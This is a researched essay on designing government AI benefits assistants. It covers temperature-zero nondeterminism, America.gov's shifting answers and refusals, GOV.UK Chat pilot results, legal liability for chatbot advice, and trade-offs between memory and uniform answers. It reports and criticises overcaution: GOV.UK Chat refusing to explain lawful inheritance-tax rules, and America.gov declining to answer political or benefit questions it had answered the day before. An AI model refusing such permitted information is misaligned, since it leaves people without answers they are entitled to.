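The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the responses were still factually consistent at that point. Counting different texts can therefore greatly overstate how often the substantive answer changes.

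The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a system for running language models. An agency that runs its own model could use this method, but one that rents a model has to rely on its provider.

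Later measurements confirm that setting the temperature to zero isn't enough to guarantee identical outputs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that repeating the same prompt at that setting gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Small changes to the prompt raised these figures to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. Both models are small and old, and the figures again include any difference in the text, whether or not the facts changed.

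Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to diverge between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny early rounding differences can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. Some of these models also ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1, given the same problem twice at temperature zero, reached the same correct answer by two different derivations, one about 13% longer than the other.

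The prompt may also change unnoticed, because many systems insert the current date into the hidden instructions. In *Dating the Model* (2026), changing only that date affected Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test more than changing the batch size, numerical precision or hardware did. The effect was small, with a standard deviation of 0.78% of the average score. A benefits assistant needs the date because deadlines depend on it, so a test should set the same date for both users.

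An office doesn't have to eliminate all this variation. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a model can vary within a controlled process as long as the outcome of the process is fixed. If the rules program calculates the 400 and a fixed sentence states it, the model can word its greeting in 80 ways without affecting what Tom is told about the grant.

### America.gov's first two days

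America.gov's answers changed the day after it opened on 29 September 2026. Reporters and other users asked it about political claims by President Trump. On the first day it contradicted several of them, answering, for example, that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. The next day some users received refusals, but the change was only partial.

In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) reports asking the chatbot at about 9:15 on the second morning who won the 2020 election. It refused to answer, saying it does not provide "political commentary". It also refused an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. In Florida, different wordings of the question got different responses. By the time the article appeared later that day, Lotz was again getting answers like those from the first day.

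Reports about inflation also conflict. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* cites a CNN reporter who found that on the second day the chatbot refused to say whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. On the same day, according to The Straits Times, it answered a question about the "worst inflation" under Biden and cited official price data. The questions were worded differently, so this wasn't an exact repeat of the same test.

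In one affected question, a user asked how many people would lose Medicaid and other services because of Trump's 2025 budget law. The New Republic reports that the chatbot first answered with a Congressional Budget Office forecast that 10.4 million people would lose their health cover by 2034. A day later it declined to estimate how legislation would change benefits. An operator's definition of "political" questions can therefore determine whether people get official information about a public programme.

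The New Republic's headline attributes the change to deliberate reprogramming, but nobody has confirmed this. Experts who spoke to Lotz offered several other explanations:

- The questions may sit so close to the limit of what the chatbot treats as political that chance decides.
- The service uses both Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which may handle them differently.
- The site may store some answers and reuse them for up to two hours.

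A stored answer couldn't by itself have lasted from the first afternoon to the next morning, but it could have caused a chance refusal to be repeated for a while. An overnight change to the instructions would explain why refusals appeared in several places at once, but not, on its own, why others still got answers or why Lotz's answers came back. Several causes may have combined. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's restrictions.

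Personal memory probably didn't cause the differences, since the site kept no chat history at launch. People can evidently get different answers from an assistant that has almost no information about them. The assistant did have their approximate location, which might have contributed, but results from a few reporters in different states aren't enough to show that it did.

A paired test should control for time and version. If the office had tested Ines on the first day and Tom on the second, it might have blamed his profile for a change that affected everyone. Sending both requests together, in random order, protects against this. The office should also record which model answered, which version of the instructions and documents it used, and whether the reply came from storage. With such a log, America.gov's operators could probably have found the cause in an afternoon. If they published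 each change to the instructions with its date, outsiders could also tell a policy decision from an accident.

### What each part of the design contributes

No published study appears to remove the parts of this design one at a time and measure how much disagreement returns. An office could use the paired test to do this by switching off one part, running the same pairs again and comparing the disagreement rates. It would also need to switch off parts in combination, because one working part can hide the effect of losing another. For instance, if the assistant asks every parent afresh for their income, letting old chats back into the prompt may have little effect on the amount. Without those fixed questions, the assistant could take the wrong income from the same chats.

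Until someone runs that experiment, the case for each part rests on how it works and on studies of something similar:

| Part | Variation it removes | What remains | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from official sources | Different versions of the rule recalled from training | Different passages for different wordings, and errors in the source | Moderate for accuracy, weak for consistency. New York's audit made only spot checks |
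| Neutral search query | Effects of profile and writing style on the search | A misread scheme, date or place | Weak. The case rests on how search works |
| Fixed questions and confirmed facts | Differences caused by asking people in different ways | Misunderstood questions and careless confirmation | Indirect. Tests show that asking questions improves answers, but don't compare users |
| Stateless rules program | All variation in the result once the facts and rule version are the same | Wrong facts, coding errors and open-textured terms | Strong, because it follows from how the program works |
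| Exclusion of memory | Effects of stored profiles and old chats | Writing style, session history and chance | Strong that separate calls block memory. Moderate that memory changes answers, from studies outside government such as that of Jain and colleagues |
| Answer record and checked rendering | Missing or altered amounts, deadlines and exceptions | Emphasis, tone and mistakes by the checker | Indirect. The prompt that Yousefi and colleagues tested narrowed gaps, but it was only an instruction |
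| Repeatable model runs (optional) | Changes caused by server load when the prompt is identical | Any difference in the prompt, model or instructions | Strong but narrow. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies from one model and one prompt |

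## What the separation costs in usefulness

Keeping user context out of an answer also prevents the assistant from doing some of the things a helpful clerk would do. Suppose Tom claims the new-parent grant and comes back eight weeks later to ask why no money has arrived. An assistant with no record of his claim has to ask which grant he means, whereas a clerk who remembered him would know, and might also mention a childcare scheme he had never heard of.

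Government assistants also reply slowly, refuse questions and give half-answers, but the separation causes only some of this:

| Loss | Main cause | Does it come from the separation? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | The assistant doesn't reuse what people said in earlier chats | Mostly |
| No continuity through a long claim | No memory between visits, and no access to the office's case file | Partly |
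| Missed prompts about other entitlements | The assistant answers only the question, and can't see old chats that point to another scheme | Partly |
| Slower replies | Large models, extra steps, and checks that must finish before the reply appears | Partly |
| Refusals of advice | The operator's policy on what the assistant may say | No |
| Partial answers | Passages the search misses and details the model drops | No. An answer record should reduce them |

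If an office put Tom's old chats back into the prompt, the assistant would regain some continuity but would still refuse the same questions.

### What GOV.UK Chat's users reported

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. The first, on the web, had 10,136 users. In the second, 641 people received a test version of the GOV.UK app and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied with it. Some participants said it had saved them a phone call.

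The survey appears to have had only 45 responses, so each percentage has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. People who volunteer to test a government app may also be more patient with it than the average claimant.

Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If its 90% accuracy applies only to the questions it answers, then of every 100 questions in scope:

- about 79 get a complete and accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90)
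- about 9 get an answer that falls short in some way
- 12 get no answer.

In the web pilot, Chat sometimes gave no answer because it couldn't confidently handle the way a user had phrased a question. GDS responded by letting Chat ask a clarifying question. This adds a turn to the conversation, but it is worthwhile if the user would otherwise get no answer.

An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS attributes this mainly to the latest models, which are more powerful but slower. It chose accuracy over speed. When it simulated faster replies, satisfaction rose. It is considering *streaming*, which shows the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but this would require redesigning some safety checks.

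The same problem would affect any design that checks the finished wording. A checker can't detect that a reply leaves out the deadline until it has checked the last line, so the reader has to wait. Fixed sentences can avoid this wait because the rules program takes almost no time and officials have already approved the sentences that state its result. Tom could read "400 a year" and "20 March" while the model is still generating the explanation.

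None of these results measures how much the separation reduces Chat's usefulness. Measuring that would require comparing Chat with a version that used people's histories freely, and GDS doesn't report such a comparison.

### Refusals and half-answers

Chat refused to tell Which? tester Ruby Flanagan how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. She then asked how to reduce the *value* of the estate for inheritance tax purposes, and Chat still wouldn't answer.

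The refusal comes from a policy against giving advice that is stricter than the separation requires. Tax exemptions are rules too, so an assistant could list them with their conditions, keeping the substance the same for everyone, and leave the choice to the person. If Tom asks whether to claim the grant now or wait for a missing payslip, the assistant can tell him that the deadline is 20 March and that later claims need good cause, and let him decide.

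The omissions in Chat's answer on rental income have a different cause. The answer also left out that mortgage interest isn't a simple deductible expense. An assistant with a complete record of what landlords need to know would have told Flanagan this, and everyone else, without needing her history.

People who get a refusal may ask a general chatbot instead, so an office that counts a refusal as a safe outcome is ignoring what the person does next. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, already worries about the answers people will get from such tools. *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* (Rees) describes how search engines and AI summaries gave businesses wrong deadlines for value-added tax earlier this year. HMRC traced the mistake to one website, which other sites had copied. Nobody seems to have tracked where users go after a refusal,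 so the size of this problem is unknown.

### What individual help is worth

The best evidence on the value of individual help comes from an experiment without any AI. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for SNAP, the US food assistance scheme, but hadn't enrolled. They assigned people at random to one of three groups and counted how many enrolled within nine months:

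| Group | Enrolled |
|---|---|
| No contact beyond the usual | 6% |
| Information that they were probably eligible | 11% |
| The same information, plus an offer of help with applying | 18% |

Information alone added 5 percentage points to enrolment, and the offer of help added another 7. The help cost more per person enrolled than information alone, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Benefits Data Trust's *Targeted Outreach and Application Assistance Triples SNAP Enrollment Among Seniors* puts the marginal cost at $65 per enrolled household, far less than the average of $1,300 a year in food assistance. The charity provided the help, so it had an interest in the result, but the cost estimate came from the economists.

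The experiment is evidence against an assistant that only gives the answer, since that assistant would resemble the group that reached 11%. It isn't a strong argument against uniform answers, because the charity's staff helped people fill in the application over the phone, which doesn't require stating the rule differently to different people. An office could give Ines and Tom the same substantive answer and still spend an hour on Tom's form.

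It doesn't show that software could replace the person on the phone. Recent trials of AI benefits assistants don't show this either, because they have mostly tested the assistants with staff.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a suggested answer beside each question. The researchers had written these suggestions in advance so that they could set the "chatbot's" accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

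| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Suggestions helped on average, but the gains levelled off. On the hardest questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still scored just 65%, because they often rejected good advice. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so caseworkers often accepted bad advice when they would probably have been right on their own. A parent with no training would presumably find it even harder to tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

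*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes the same project's 14-week pilot of a real chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. There were signs that it made their job less of a strain, but too few people answered the final survey to be sure. The project's headline claim that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40% comes from the experiment with prewritten suggestions. The 40% must be a relative figure, since accuracy in that experiment rose by an average of 21 percentage points from a base of 49%.

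### Whether the same answer serves people equally

The case for uniform answers rests largely on fairness. In the experiments by Poole-Dayan et al. and Kearney et al., models gave some groups worse or different answers for reasons unrelated to the question. An official assistant that does this is acting on the state's behalf, and Tom can't detect it because he never sees what Ines was told.

Others argue that identical answers can be unfair too, because people differ in what they can do with them. Public administration researchers use the term *administrative burden* for the work of learning and complying with government rules, and the stress and stigma that come with it. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that these burdens fall hardest on people who are poor or ill. It cites research in which about half of SNAP-eligible people wrongly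 believed they were ineligible, and 27% of likely eligible people who hadn't enrolled cited stigma. On this view, an assistant that gives Ines and Tom the same correct paragraph has not treated them equally when Ines reads it in a minute and Tom gives up halfway.

Jo and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had been denied SNAP benefits at least once and let them try an assistant built on GPT-4o. Some expected to speak more freely to a machine because they would feel less watched. That is a benefit of a conversational service, but these ten can't represent the people who struggle most. The researchers recruited them from a Reddit forum, nine had at least a bachelor's degree, and they rated their digital skills at 4 out of 5 on average.

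Defenders of uniform answers can accept nearly all of this. The separation still lets the office use shorter sentences, another language, more patience or a phone call. The experts who advised Jo and colleagues wanted a fifth-grade reading level with all the necessary details preserved, which is close to what good presentation means here. Letting a model decide who is struggling is also a problem, because it would have to infer this from signals such as spelling and past complaints, and models have given people worse answers based on those same signals.

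A stronger objection to the separation is that presentation has limits. Some people need to hear one thing to do today, and they may miss it in a reply that also contains the conditions, the exception, the source and a warning that the figure is an estimate. Offering extra help to everyone may not reach them either, because open offers can favour people who are already managing fairly well. In the Pennsylvania experiment, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found that the people who enrolled because of the letters or the help had higher incomes and were less ill than the average person who enrolled without either.

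Suppose 60 of every 100 parents like Tom act correctly on a standard reply, and 80 do on a freely adapted one. The remaining 20 include 5 who would have claimed on time with the standard reply but missed the deadline because the adapted one left it out. Supporters of tailoring emphasise the net gain of 20, while opponents object that 5 people lost 400 a year because the office itself misled them. A checked rendering is meant to keep most of the gain without those 5 losses, but the argument for it weakens if the gain depends on leaving information out. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for government benefits.

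Most of what remains of the dispute is about staff time. If the office has one appointment left this week, giving it to Tom means Ines waits. User context could reasonably affect who gets the appointment without changing either parent's grant. But the office should choose by published criteria, such as a deadline within ten days or an earlier refused claim, rather than by a model's estimate of who sounds confused. Applying a rule uniformly is not a benefit if the rule is wrong, as Robodebt showed.

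### Relying on the answer

An answer is less useful if people can't safely act on it. According to Which?, a UK taxpayer who follows a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC may have to honour its wrong advice only if the taxpayer had good reason to trust it and applying the law anyway would be unfair enough to count as an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it directly influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would end up worse off.

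Which? thinks a chatbot's mistake is unlikely to meet that test, because the app links to the official guidance and repeatedly tells people to check it. So the warnings that make Chat more honest also leave the risk with the user. If Tom has to read the guidance page to be safe, Chat has only helped him find it.

A Canadian tribunal was less willing to let a company rely on its other web pages. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man booked flights after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to a page on the airline's site, under which customers could not claim the fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for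 negligent misrepresentation, because it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Mr Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

That decision concerned a private company, and small-claims rulings of this kind don't bind other courts. Claims against governments can fail even when the official advice was plainly wrong. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder on a disability pension asked how much he could earn without losing it. Navy staff gave him out-of-date information and an out-of-date form. He relied on the advice, took overtime and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court ruled against him, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only where a statute authorises them, and wrong advice from an official can't change the statute.

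Anyone building an assistant would recognise the problem in Richmond's case, where Navy staff were still giving out the old version of a rule after Congress had changed it. Separating the rules from their presentation makes that mistake less likely, and a dated receipt showing the facts and the rule version would help a claimant prove what the assistant told her. Neither necessarily makes the answer binding. Labelling 400 as an estimate is honest, but it also makes the statement conditional, and HMRC looks for unconditional advice.

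The grant office could remedy missed deadlines by stating in the regulation that a wrong date from the official assistant counts as good cause for a late claim. The regulation would then authorise the payment, which should avoid the obstacle in *Richmond*, at least if the statute lets the office define good cause. This remedy would not help a parent who had turned down work because the assistant overstated her grant.

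### Facts people can reuse

Having to repeat oneself is the most irritating loss and among the easiest to reduce. The office can give Tom a short record of the facts he has confirmed, to use when he asks his next question. Each entry would give the fact's exact definition, its source and a date after which he must supply it again. His household's gross income for a finished tax year rarely changes, so if he copied it from a document, another scheme that defines income the same way could use it. Who lives with him can change in a week, so the assistant should ask each time.

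Software that carries facts from one form to another is already being tested. Chen and colleagues report that in December 2025 Nava Labs, which built the caseworkers' chatbot, was piloting an assistant that draws on several sources to complete benefit applications.

When Tom asks why the money from a long claim hasn't arrived, the answer is in the office's case file, not his past chats. The file records when his claim came in and which document is missing. An assistant with access to it could pick up where he left off without remembering any earlier conversation. This could probably provide most of the continuity people want, but it requires sign-in and a connection to the office's own systems, which is much harder to build than a chat history.

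### Suggestions kept apart from determinations

The office can tell people about other entitlements in a separate step after the determination. For the grant, it could show everyone with a newborn the same list of schemes that matter to most new parents. This uses only a legally relevant fact. With Tom's permission, another model call could then read his history and add suggestions to the list, such as a debt advice service.

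Such a step can't change his 400, but it can still treat people unequally. Ines might hear about a tax relief because she asks about company accounts, while Tom hears about budgeting. The common list reduces this inequality. It also helps to let the suggesting model name a scheme but never state whether someone qualifies. Each suggestion then leads to a fresh determination with its own questions.

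SNAP Screener, a small US website, already divides the work in roughly this way. Its chatbot, as Molin describes it, sends people who want to know whether they are eligible, and for how much, to the site's calculator, questions about work requirements to a different tool, and people who want help from the state to their local office. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* likewise describes quick answers to common questions, such as which documents to bring, as the strongest use for chatbots.

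The UK government is testing a much more personal service. In January 2026 it chose Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to help build an assistant for jobseekers on GOV.UK. The assistant is supposed to give tailored career advice, direct people to suitable services and keep context between visits so users don't have to start again each time. Users are also meant to be able to control what it remembers and opt out. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* describes the assistant as entirely optional.

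Memory makes more sense here than in a benefits calculator, because two people with the same qualifications may want different careers, and good advice takes account of what each has said before. But a jobseeker will also ask how many hours she can work before her benefit falls, and that answer shouldn't depend on how enthusiastic she sounded in an earlier conversation. Anthropic doesn't say whether the assistant separates the two kinds of question. Giving users control over their stored data wouldn't guarantee that separation, because a person can approve every item in her profile without knowing how any of it affects an answer.

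The pilot's value is still unproven. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records a question to the minister, Ian Murray, about the pilot's effect on satisfaction, call volumes and accuracy. He replied on 16 March that the pilot would finish soon and that an evaluation would follow. No results seem to have appeared since. The government originally planned to evaluate each stage before starting the next, with a possible national launch from late 2027 (*AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, 2025).

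### Passing people to staff

Some questions need a person, however good the software is. According to CNA, Singapore's public service uses chat.gov.sg to supplement its helplines, and people with complicated or personal questions still have to talk to an officer. CNA doesn't mention an automatic transfer to an officer, so people apparently have to make contact themselves and explain the problem again.

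GOV.UK Chat has the same gap. Some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, and the Government Digital Service is working on a way to transfer users to departmental staff within the same chat. Whether staff will have time for them depends partly on how many questions the chatbot can answer. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* cites research suggesting that Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. That figure is an upper limit from a launch announcement, and the remaining calls will be longer.

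Referring someone to an adviser they can't reach is worse than an honest refusal. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reports on research by Citizens Advice, a UK charity that wants essential services to guarantee a "right to talk to a human". Among people who had needed an essential service but couldn't reach an adviser, 44% had problems that took longer to resolve and 14% gave up. Most of this evidence concerns banks, energy firms and phone companies, but a parent with a 90-day deadline has even less time to spend trying to reach someone.

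Staff make mistakes too. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study answered only 49% of the questions correctly without suggestions. The questions were deliberately hard and the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so they would do better at their desks. Still, an officer answering Tom from memory could easily undo the consistency the rest of the system provides. She should have the same rules program and official sources as the assistant.

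Liverpool City Region plans to give its advisers AI support instead of sending young people to a chatbot. Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026) announces a partnership in which engineers will explore combining information from different public services, so that advisers can see sooner who needs help. Trained professionals will make every decision about a young person's support. Work starts in January 2027. The partners will agree how to share data and assess the privacy risks before they access or use any personal information.

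An adviser who sees everything can also bring user context back into the decision. If the grant office forwards months of Tom's chats with his late claim, the officer judging whether he had good cause for the delay will read that he complained about another office last spring. She needs his confirmed facts, the program's trace and his reason in his own words. Tom, like any other late claimant, can tell her anything else he wants her to consider.
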